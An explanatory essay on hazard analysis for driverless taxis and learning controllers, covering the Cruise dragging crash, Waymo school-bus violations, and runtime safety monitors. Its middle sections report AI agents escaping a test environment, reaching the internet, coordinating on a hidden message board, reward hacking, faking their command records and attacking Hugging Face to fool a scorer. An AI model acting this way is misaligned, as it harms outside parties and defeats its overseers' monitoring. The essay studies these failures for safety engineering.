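A driverless taxi works among people who do unexpected things, but its controller normally stays the same between software releases. Every car in the fleet runs the same version. When Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, the recall applied to software released before 5 November, as Carscoops reported. Recordings from the road can shape the next release, but a car does not learn on the way to its next passenger. (Each release is in effect a new controller, which matters when regulators have to approve updates.)

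A robotaxi's controller has fixed settings, but the car can meet traffic situations that nobody anticipated. If it fails in a way that nobody listed, either the analysis left out a situation or the developers wrongly believed that the car could handle the situation, since the settings have not changed since the analysis.

### Harm without a fault

Car makers have separate standards for parts that break and for parts that work but are not good enough. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the ISO 26262 series covers system failures, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system's performance limits or its intended function. ISO (2022) defines the subject of ISO 21448, the safety of the intended functionality, as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". These can lie in the specification, for example if it omits what the car should do at an unlit traffic light,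 or in performance, for example if a working camera cannot pick out a pedestrian against a low sun.

The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. The examples here are illustrative.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car stops at a red light | Low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera, as tests have shown |
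| Unknown | The car copes with a carnival float that nobody planned for | No example exists until someone finds one |

Developers are meant to shrink both hazardous areas. They start by looking for triggering conditions, which are features of the surroundings that could turn an insufficiency into a hazard. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024 Review* describes this search as a core requirement of the standard. For the camera, the engineers would list low sun, then test the car at different sun angles to find those at which it misses people. They could then add a radar or keep the car off westbound roads at sunset. Once further tests confirm that the remedy works, the scenario counts as known and safe.

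Developers have to search for hazardous scenarios they don't yet know about. They drive many miles on public roads, vary scenarios at random in simulation and study other companies' accidents. Once a scenario is found, engineers can work on it. A draft of ISO's *Road vehicles* has a separate chapter on evaluating unknown hazardous scenarios. At the end, the developer has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

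An analysis of triggering conditions suits a learned controller better than an FMEA does, because it can include hazards that occur when no part is broken. But engineers who find a hundred hazardous scenarios still don't know how many remain.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her and then dragged her along the road. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise (2024) published a report by its lawyers and an analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combines the timelines from both documents.

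| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | On the street | In the robotaxi's software |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The pedestrian crosses the robotaxi's lane against the signal | It predicts that she will be out of the way, and the car speeds up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | She is in the path of a Nissan in the next lane | The predicted paths of the two are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider one |
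| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | It predicts that neither will enter the robotaxi's path |
| −0.78 | She lands 21.5 feet ahead of the robotaxi | Its tracking of her has become intermittent |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi is travelling at 19.1 mph | It commands braking and steering because something occupies the road ahead |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph | It registers a side impact |
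| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops with her underneath | It selects a pullover |
| 1.83 | The robotaxi moves off again | It does not recognise that she is there |
| 5.8 | Her body is resisting the car's motion | A mismatch in wheel speeds puts the car into a degraded state |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good, 20 feet further on | |

The car pulled over because its software had mistakenly classified the collision as a side impact. The software located the collision using the tracks of nearby objects from just before it. The pedestrian was lying low and close to the front of the car, where the laser scanners could detect only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the track placed her beside the car. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over to the outermost lane, out of the traffic, after a side impact.

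The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in the map kept the software from detecting this, so it searched for somewhere else to stop. The software also treated any object other than a vehicle as a person when it chose its response to a collision. The car therefore responded as though it had hit a person at its side, but it still drove on after a twentieth of a second.

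The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to the left camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. A monitor meant for malfunctions finally stopped the car, responding to a difference between one rear wheel and the others. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident, and Koopman takes this as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies of the kind ISO 21448 covers. Before the impact, the car's logic did not allow for the possibility that two other road users might collide and one might end up in the car's lane. After the impact, the car had no adequate way to recognise a person underneath it.

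#### Could the car have avoided her?

Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have been unable to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi's impact would have prevented contact. The Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that moment. Koopman also argues that there was physically enough time to stop.

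Exponent allowed a human driver 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake. The total of at least 3.1 seconds is longer than the 2.9 seconds between the two collisions, so a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. But Exponent also says that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman objects that the analysis compares the car with a human at one moment and with an immature robot at another.

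Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2024) criticises the heavy redactions in the published evidence and describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. Since the finding about the alert driver goes against Exponent's client, it is probably more reliable than the finding about avoidability.

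#### A narrow repair and a broad one

Cruise recalled 950 units in November 2023. The recall report describes a collision detection subsystem that could make the car pull over when it should stay put after hitting a person "positioned low on the ground" in its path. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2023), Cruise sent the remedy to its supervised test cars over the air. Cruise said the car would have stayed where it was on 2 October if it had been running the new software.

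This repair deals with the dragging. The recall text does not mention the failure to foresee a collision between other road users, although Cruise wrote more generally that it had updated the software to address "the underlying issues".

Koopman favours a broader rule, under which a car that has hit something waits briefly for a remote assistant before it moves. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also says that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging. The rule would work even for collisions that nobody has described, much as NASA's limiter on the F-15 worked against a runaway command from any cause. However, a car may then block traffic after a harmless bump. Cruise had already been criticised for stranded cars, and Koopman suspects that this influenced the design.

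Cruise employees called tracking the pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". The full sequence, with a second car and a person thrown from its roof, was improbable, but an analyst using STPA wouldn't need to imagine it. They would ask in what context pulling over is unsafe, and a person under the car is an obvious answer. A cyclist who falls or a child who runs out could also end up there. The question is easier to ask after an accident, but it concerns an ordinary consequence of hitting a pedestrian, however the collision starts.

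### Waymo and the school buses

A stopped school bus is a foreseeable traffic situation. Drivers in Texas must stop and wait when the bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. According to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025), Waymo identified software problems that contributed to its cars slowing to stop for a bus and then driving past it. In ISO 21448's terms, the stopped school bus was a known scenario that still contained unknown hazardous cases.

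NHTSA opened an evaluation in October 2025. Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November and filed a recall on 10 December. The violations continued:

- In Austin, the school district had counted 24 in the school year by 20 January, as Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reported.
- CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* puts the number since the November update at four or more, while BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* says the district lists at least five after Waymo's assurance of a fix.
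- In Atlanta, schools had recorded nine since May 2025, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*.

If five of Austin's 24 incidents came after the fix, the rate fell from roughly six a month (19 in about three months of term) to two or three a month (five in two months that included the winter holiday). These numbers are small, and nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars met in each period, but the drop suggests that the update helped and did not fully solve the problem.

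In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives its scope as 2,895 vehicles. The blog post Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) quotes the agency's filing, which places "a majority" of the incidents it had identified after 17 November 2025. The total is not public. If the count runs to autumn 2026, it covers about three months of term before the update and nine after it, so 60% of the incidents would fall after the update even if it had halved the rate. The later incidents show that the hazard remained, but the update may still have reduced it.

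Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holiday, and a car can pass a bus without being cited. The query is not a finding against the company.

#### A remote assistant who said no

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes one of the Austin violations in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

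Here the car had stopped and asked for help, as Koopman thinks the Cruise car should have done, but the remote assistant gave the wrong answer. An FMEA could include the row "remote assistant misreads the scene". The analyst would then have to ask why a person with a video link would recognise flashing lights better than the software, and what the car should do if the two disagree. A cautious rule would keep the car waiting while its sensors still detect a stop arm.

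The Austin school district proposed a simpler remedy, asking Waymo to stop operating in the mornings and afternoons while school buses carried pupils. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company would not suspend service because it believed its software fixes were sufficient. Restricting the cars' operating hours would have removed the hazard without anyone having to understand its cause, but it would also have meant fewer rides during some of the busiest hours.

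### Estimating what nobody has seen

The unknown area cannot be counted, but a record of past surprises gives some information about it. Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 unusual events and engineers have sorted them into types. Some types, such as a mattress on the road, appear hundreds of times. Others appear once. If 1,200 of the events are of types that appear only once, the chance that the next event is of a new type is about

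*P*(new) ≈ *n*₁/*N* = 1,200/10,000 = 12%

where *n*₁ is the number of types with a single event and *N* is the total number of events. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

If we remove one event at random from the record of 10,000, the chance that its type appears nowhere in the other 9,999 is exactly 12%, because 1,200 of the events are each the only one of their type. The next event on the road relates to the full record in nearly the same way, so the chance that its type is missing from the record is about 12%.

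The types that have appeared once are thus used to estimate how likely unseen types are. A record with many such types suggests that more surprises remain than one in which every type has appeared many times. This estimate concerns new types of event, whereas the 3/*N* bound concerns the failure rate of an unchanging system. The estimate relies on several assumptions.

The estimate assumes that the next event comes from the same mixture as the old ones, which is false when the service moves to a city with snow or trams. It also assumes that events are independent. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that a power failure in San Francisco put out the traffic lights in December 2025, and Waymo's cars stopped and blocked other traffic. If 500 cars each add an entry for one power failure, the estimate drops to 1,200/10,500, or 11.4%, even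 though the entries cover only about one new situation.

*The types are sensible and fixed in advance.* An engineer could file the Cruise collision under an existing type, "pedestrian in the road", or under a new one, "pedestrian thrown from the roof of another car". If the types are narrow enough, every event is unique and the estimate rises to 100%, so the estimate is most useful for comparing records that engineers have sorted by the same rules.

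A driverless taxi's records may omit events that matter, because a car that doesn't detect anything unusual may not save a recording. Cameras on the buses documented the Austin violations.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the 12% includes both safe and hazardous new situations. To estimate the risk, an analyst also needs to know how often the car mishandles a new situation. Past first encounters offer a rough guide if engineers recorded how the car behaved before they changed the software.

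### Rare events and average crash rates

Cruise's chief executive called the October collision an "extremely rare event" and an "edge case", and cited the company's overall safety record when he kept the fleet on the road. Koopman replies that calling a mishap unreasonable to expect does not prevent similar ones. He argues that robotaxis will meet severe and messy situations, and that the opportunities for disastrous decisions in scenarios designers consider unforeseeable "seem numerous".

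Arithmetic supports him if there are enough kinds of rare event. Compare two imaginary cities, in each of which a car meets a dangerous surprise once every 10,000 miles:

| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | Once in a million miles | Once in a billion miles |
| Surprises in 10 million miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds seen by then | Practically all 100 | Just under 1,000 |
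| Fall in the rate if engineers fix every kind seen | Almost 100% | About 1% |

Developers in City A can drive, find failures and fix them until few are left, but the same effort achieves almost nothing in City B, even though each surprise there is a thousand times rarer. Developers can tell which kind of city they are in from the Good–Turing estimate, which would be close to zero in City A and 99% in City B. Real traffic is between the two, and a developer in a place like City B needs responses that work for whole families of events, such as staying put after any collision.

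Developers answer that their cars should be judged by how many people get hurt. In its statement announcing the school bus recall, Waymo said that it has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). That is about 92% fewer. This is a strong reply because a crash rate includes harm from every cause, so if unforeseen situations were injuring many pedestrians, those injuries would already show up in the rate.

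Fast reactions may account for part of the advantage. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation that covers, among other things, whether the car drove appropriately for a school zone.

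The twelvefold figure comes from the company itself. How much weight it deserves depends on how many miles it is based on and whether the human drivers in the comparison used similar streets. It also averages over software releases, so part of the record comes from controllers that are no longer in use.

A good average is also weak evidence about very rare harm. The October collision was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles. The day before, that clean record was still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one such injury every 1.7 million miles. Roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven on US roads, so a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse.

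Crash rates can also miss a specific hazard. None of the school bus violations that the NTSB began investigating in January 2026 involved a collision, so they don't count toward the crash rate. In one case BGR describes, the car drove past the bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

Waymo's chief safety officer says that the company's cars are also better than human drivers around school buses, and notes that people in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. But Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis, so the totals don't show which are safer. A fair comparison needs the share of stopped buses that each group passes, and in its statement Waymo says only that its cars encounter "thousands" of school buses a week nationwide.

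## Learned behaviour that designers had not listed

A controller that keeps learning after deployment can develop behaviour it did not have when its developers tested it. A robotaxi can meet street conditions its developers did not expect, but its software stays the same until the next release. Before deploying a learning controller, an analyst can inspect its current policy, its learning rule and the actions its designers permit. She can't inspect the data it will learn from, because they don't exist yet, so she can only identify a range of policies it might learn.

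### The set of reachable policies

Write π₀ for the policy on delivery, *U* for the learning rule and *d*ₙ for the data that arrive at step *n*. Each step turns one policy into the next:

πₙ = *U*(πₙ₋₁, *d*ₙ)

If *D* is the set of all data the surroundings could supply, the policies the controller could have after *n* steps are

*R*ₙ = {*U*(π, *d*) : π in *R*ₙ₋₁, *d* in *D*}, starting from *R*₀ = {π₀}

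To show that the controller will stay safe, the analyst has to show that every policy in every *R*ₙ is safe. She knows π₀ and *U* exactly but has to estimate *D*. If she forgets some kind of data, her set will not include the policies it leads to, and the calculation will not show that they are missing.

Two members of the set can be very different. Imagine a warehouse vehicle that passes the same blind corner many times and chooses each time between slowing down and keeping full speed. Slowing always earns 8 points. Full speed earns 10 if the corner is clear and −8 if a worker steps out and the vehicle has to brake hard. The vehicle stores an estimate *v* of what each choice earns, picks the choice with the higher estimate, and then corrects that estimate by a tenth of the error:

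*v* ← *v* + 0.1 · (points − *v*)

The estimates start at 9 for full speed and 8 for slowing. Two identical vehicles each pass the corner 21 times, and a worker steps out once.

| | Worker on the first pass | Worker on the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for full speed at the start | 9 | 9 |
| After 20 clear passes at full speed | Does not happen | 9.88 |
| After the near miss | 7.3 | 8.09 |
| Choice from then on | Slow down | Full speed |

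The first vehicle slows down permanently. It never tries full speed again, so it gets no data showing that the corner is usually clear. The second still favours full speed after its near miss. The two vehicles had the same code and starting values and met the same number of workers, but in a different order.

An inspection on delivery would have found no difference between the vehicles. The learning rule didn't malfunction in the second vehicle either. Full speed averages 9.1 points over the 21 passes, so the scoring favours it. The first vehicle is cautious only because it had bad luck on its first pass.

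This set has only two members, so the analyst can examine both. A rule against full speed at the corner would make the data irrelevant. The controller on NASA's F-15 had 23 learned weights, and the designers could limit each one. Large language models, which write text and increasingly operate computers, have billions of weights, and nobody can usefully describe their reachable set.

The developers of a frozen controller face the same problem, but only until training ends.

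### Hide-and-seek

Even simple rules can lead to policies that nobody expected. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps, which the agents could also lock in place. The hiders gained a point at each moment when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' points were the reverse. The seekers had to stand still at the start of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The points did not depend on what anyone did with the boxes or ramps.

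| Games played, roughly | New strategy |
|---|---|
| The first few million | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb over the walls |
| 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps out of reach before building |
| 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| Later still | Hiders lock the boxes as well |

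The designers had expected the locked ramps to be the last new strategy, but about 270 million games later the seekers began to ride boxes. The simulator let an agent holding a box push itself along whether or not the agent was on the floor, and the box moved with it. The designers had written this rule but had not foreseen that an agent could use it to ride.

Each new strategy also changed the data the other team learned from. For the seekers, *D* includes whatever the hiders do, so a list of possible data based on the first games would not have included shelters.

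These surprises were harmless, and the researchers were hoping for new strategies. But a developer who watched from the 110 millionth game to the 380 millionth could easily have concluded that the policies had finished changing.

### Wrong reward or wrong goal

In reward exploitation, a policy earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend, so the fault lies in the score. In goal misgeneralisation, the score is sound, but the policy has learned to pursue a different goal that coincided with the intended one during training. Suppose a delivery drone trains only in forests where the customer stands in a clearing, so that flying to the nearest clearing earns full marks. When a customer later waits under the trees, the drone still flies to a clearing and scores badly. Designers can often tell the two faults apart by applying the training score to the unwanted behaviour, since only reward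 exploitation will still score well.

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's language models escaped from a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. An agent is one running copy of a model that can operate a computer. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes an earlier training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw in the set-up to reach the original and copied it. The copy earned a reward, so training made such behaviour more likely. When OpenAI later reviewed the written reasoning that its models produce as they work, it found that this kind of cheating had increased over the training runs behind the incident.

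The July test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each of which asks an agent to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. They include 198 that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Much of the discussion on the board was about cheating.

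The evidence for a misgeneralised goal is less clear. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents through an official tool, for tasks where cooperation helps. In rare cases during training, agents whose tool was switched off improvised their own communication channels, and OpenAI believes this resulted from the training with the tool. In July, agents with separate tasks cooperated on a large scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). More than 90% of them joined the attack. METR found that the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, but gave helping their "peers" as a reason to join.

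Some agents ran experiments for the group at the risk of failing their own tasks, which an agent concerned only with its own score should not do. However, recruiters looked for agents with little working time left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose because it had already seen a forbidden answer. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced the improvised cooperation. The behaviour looks like a habit of cooperation that spread beyond its intended setting, but part of it may have been ordinary reward exploitation by a group.

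### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software, so it had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have. Each agent was supposed to work alone without internet access.

The agents had access to an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI traces the trouble to the spring, when agents in training left files on this server. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and replied, and by 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run took control of the server, which crashed on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July.

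The next day, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on it, which sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, using login credentials that people had left exposed online and weaknesses in the company's software. They gained administrator-level access to parts of its production systems and copied some private data. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were probably responsible.

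OpenAI and METR give different accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for the solutions to their tasks. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the answer to any task. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, because a published paper on the test described such a check. According to METR, they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

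METR's account seems better supported, since agents that could calculate the answers had little reason to steal them. METR read the agents' reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, though it relied heavily on another AI model to analyse them and warns that this model made mistakes. METR also understands that OpenAI had never switched on the check. If so, the agents could have submitted their calculated answers and passed.

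#### Were the models still learning?

The models' weights probably did not change during the attack, because OpenAI calls the July runs evaluations, and an evaluation normally uses a fixed copy of a model. The main model had learned earlier, when agents in training could use the first message board and reach the internet. OpenAI did not stop all training related to that model until 25 July, so other copies may still have been learning while the tested ones ran.

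The group of agents still adapted, because the message board gave it a memory outside the weights. An agent that joined on 11 July could read what others had discovered since 8 July, and it then behaved differently from an identical copy that had never found the board. One discovery was a way to fake the record of the commands an agent had run. This method spread through the board, and METR found faked records in about 7% of the transcripts.

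Agents that can leave notes for each other form a system that keeps learning even if every model in it is frozen, so analysts have to treat the notes as one of the parts that change.

### What the risk assessment had listed

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a new family of models, is dated 9 July, two days before the attack. It covers GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4, with level 4 for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

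| Subject | In the system card | In July |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding the task | More common than in the previous model, but still rare | About 700 agents joined an attack outside their tasks |
| Credentials | One case of using stored credentials without permission | Agents used credentials they had found online |
| Security controls | Evading them is an example of level 3 | Agents got round several |
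| Deception | Mostly false claims of success | Agents researched ways to falsify their records |
| A broader misaligned plan | Seen only in artificial tests of the monitor | Hundreds of agents worked together to defeat the scorer |
| Attacks on well-defended systems | The models could not complete one alone in testing | Agents took over parts of a company's production systems |

In the card, OpenAI had anticipated the kinds of action in the first three rows and, to some extent, the fourth. The actions in the last two rows involve a scale and degree of coordination that OpenAI had not observed in the model.

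The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to a different model, a highly persistent internal one that OpenAI never intended to release and the card does not cover. The statement about attacks on well-defended systems may have been correct for GPT-5.6 working alone. One GPT-5.6 agent did run commands on Hugging Face's servers, but it reproduced a technique another agent had already used.

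The card's method for estimating misbehaviour in coding work could not have shown the coordination, because it measures one agent at a time. OpenAI took recorded sessions, had the new model write the next turn, and graded that turn. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, that chance would look negligible in such a test. But if a company runs 20,000 of these agents on a shared server, the chance that at least one starts a board is about 86%, and the others then only have to find it. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments.

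OpenAI also had evidence that was not in the card. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. An internal team had noticed the message board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board, and they advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After the crash in July, the leaders of incident response did not know that the board existed or realise how much the communication between agents mattered.

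In FMEA terms, OpenAI had already observed a failure mode, but its severity looked low because the company had not traced the effect beyond its own network.

### Could anyone have foreseen it?

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, lists five things she had wrong about the incident before she saw the data (Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). She had expected a few separate escapes, a handful of stray notes and an attempt to steal answers, but not that agents would sacrifice their own chances for the group or try to falsify their records in sophisticated ways. She held these views after OpenAI had publicly outlined the incident, so predicting the details before it happened would have been harder still.

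The agents' false belief about the scorer is probably the best evidence that nobody could have predicted this form of the attack. To list it beforehand, an analyst would have had to guess that the agents would read a paper, expect a check that OpenAI had not switched on, and break into another company to learn how to defeat that check.

The general type of behaviour was already well known. OpenAI calls reward exploitation a long-standing problem and cites work it published on the subject a decade ago. The first reports on GPT-5.6 gave a more specific warning. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* appeared before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. ExploitGym's creators had also warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. A persistent agent that is rewarded for unintended solutions will predictably look for a way round an impossible task.

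Both positions are partly right, and which one matters depends on the safety measure. A severity or occurrence score requires a fairly exact prediction, which nobody had. But engineers can decide from the type of behaviour alone that agents under test should have no route to the internet, whatever an agent's reason for seeking one. A reader of Cotra's article asked why OpenAI had not unplugged the machines. According to OpenAI's report, some tasks needed software packages or limited browsing, and the company had weighed usefulness against the threat as it understood it at the time. It has since removed the package server from that environment and is restricting outgoing connections more tightly.

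OpenAI describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. That combination may have been rare, but each part of it was common. About a fifth of the test consisted of tasks no model had solved, OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model to persist and to work in groups, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

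### Predicting what a model has not yet done

The best-tested forecasts are for models that have finished training but have not been released. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replays users' conversations with an older model. The new model writes the final reply in each conversation, and another program labels the replies for misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. In tests with GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted trends in error rates 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

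Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is easier than predicting its size. For the system card, OpenAI checked the simulation by having GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations and comparing the results with what it had actually done. Across categories of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a simulated rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically correspond to a true rate between about 7 and 15 in 100,000.

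Coding agents are harder to simulate because their commands change the computer they work on, and the simulator has to generate the computer's responses. When OpenAI showed a model one real and one simulated session and asked it to pick the real one, the model chose the simulated session 42% of the time. With a perfect simulation, it would do so 50% of the time.

These results are useful for common misbehaviour in familiar settings, but rare behaviour is much harder to catch. As with rare crashes in flight simulation, the sample may contain no example of behaviour that would still occur many times in a large service. OpenAI also searched its simulated ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. However, ordinary conversations do not reproduce the conditions of the July agents, which were working on impossible security tasks with reduced safeguards and a shared server.

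Forecasting what a model will learn in the rest of its training has much less of a track record. One approach is to measure unwanted behaviour as training proceeds and extend the trend. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that agents had probed systems outside their tasks more and more often. Plotting this at the time would have given reasonable warning of more probing.

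Whether developers get a warning also depends on what they measure. In the same review, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, while the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A team that tracked only the total would have missed the rise. In hide-and-seek, there may have been no trend to extend before the seekers started riding boxes.

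OpenAI now plans to monitor its models' written reasoning during training and to set thresholds at which staff must intervene. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. That would mean detecting behaviour after it had begun, which is easier than predicting it and may be enough if somebody acts on the alert. OpenAI had also already studied this incident when it expanded the monitoring, so the claim is weaker evidence of how the monitoring would handle a different one.

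Such monitoring works only while the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. The July agents' reasoning openly described their attempts to deceive the scorer. To see whether that might change, OpenAI tests how well its models can alter their reasoning on instruction, for example by avoiding certain words. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 1.3% of reasoning passages about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Both rates are low, but OpenAI is still investigating why the newer model's is about three times as high.

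## The X-62A and the use of a simpler safety monitor

Engineers who cannot list everything a learning controller might do can often list the outcomes the vehicle must avoid, such as flying into the ground. They can then add a second, much simpler system that monitors for those outcomes and takes control before they happen. Like NASA's limiter on the F-15's neural network, the monitor works even if nobody foresaw the cause of the problem. Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance.

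The US Air Force has relied on it since December 2022 to let machine-learned controllers fly the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16.

### Simplex and the ASTM standard

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea of a simpler safety monitor to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and others proposed in 1998. In Simplex, a high-performance controller runs the plant most of the time, while a simpler one that engineers can verify stands by. Lui Sha, who applied Simplex to aircraft in 2001, described it as using simplicity to control complexity.

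The standards body ASTM published a version for uncrewed aircraft in 2017 and revised it four years later. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known as F3269, has five main parts:

- The complex function is the controller that nobody has verified to normal aviation standards. It may be a neural network, and it may learn in service.
- The input manager checks that incoming data are in range and consistent with each other.
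- The safety monitor compares the controller's commands, or the aircraft's behaviour, with a threshold.
- The switch passes on commands from one source at a time.
- The recovery function is the backup controller.

If a failure of the complex function could destroy the aircraft, the other four parts need the highest level of assurance. The designer saves work only if those parts are much simpler than the controller they guard.

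The standard uses two boundaries. The outer one marks the states the aircraft must not enter, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. When the aircraft crosses the inner one, the monitor switches to the backup. The backup may bring the aircraft back inside the inner boundary and return control to the complex function, or it may hold the aircraft between the two boundaries indefinitely.

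This protection exists only where both the monitor and a backup work:

coverage = (conditions some monitor can judge) ∩ (conditions some backup can handle)

If the monitor works from the ground to 40,000 feet and the backup works from 5,000 to 50,000 feet, the system is covered only from 5,000 to 40,000 feet, where both work. The designer has to ensure that nobody uses the system outside that range.

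### When to switch

Suppose a delivery vehicle is driving towards a wall at speed *v*. The monitor has to switch while there is still room to stop. During the delay τ, in which the system measures the distance, decides and applies the brakes, the vehicle covers *v*τ. It then slows at a rate *a*, which takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2. The monitor must therefore switch before the distance to the wall falls below

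*d* = *v*τ + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 10 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², this is 2 + 10 = 12 metres.

On wet ground the brakes may slow the vehicle at only 3 m/s², and stopping then takes 2 + 16.7 = 18.7 metres. A monitor that still switches at 12 metres is 6.7 metres too late, and the vehicle hits the wall at √(10² − 2 · 3 · 10), or about 6.3 m/s. The monitor's code still works as its designers verified, but their proof assumed stronger braking.

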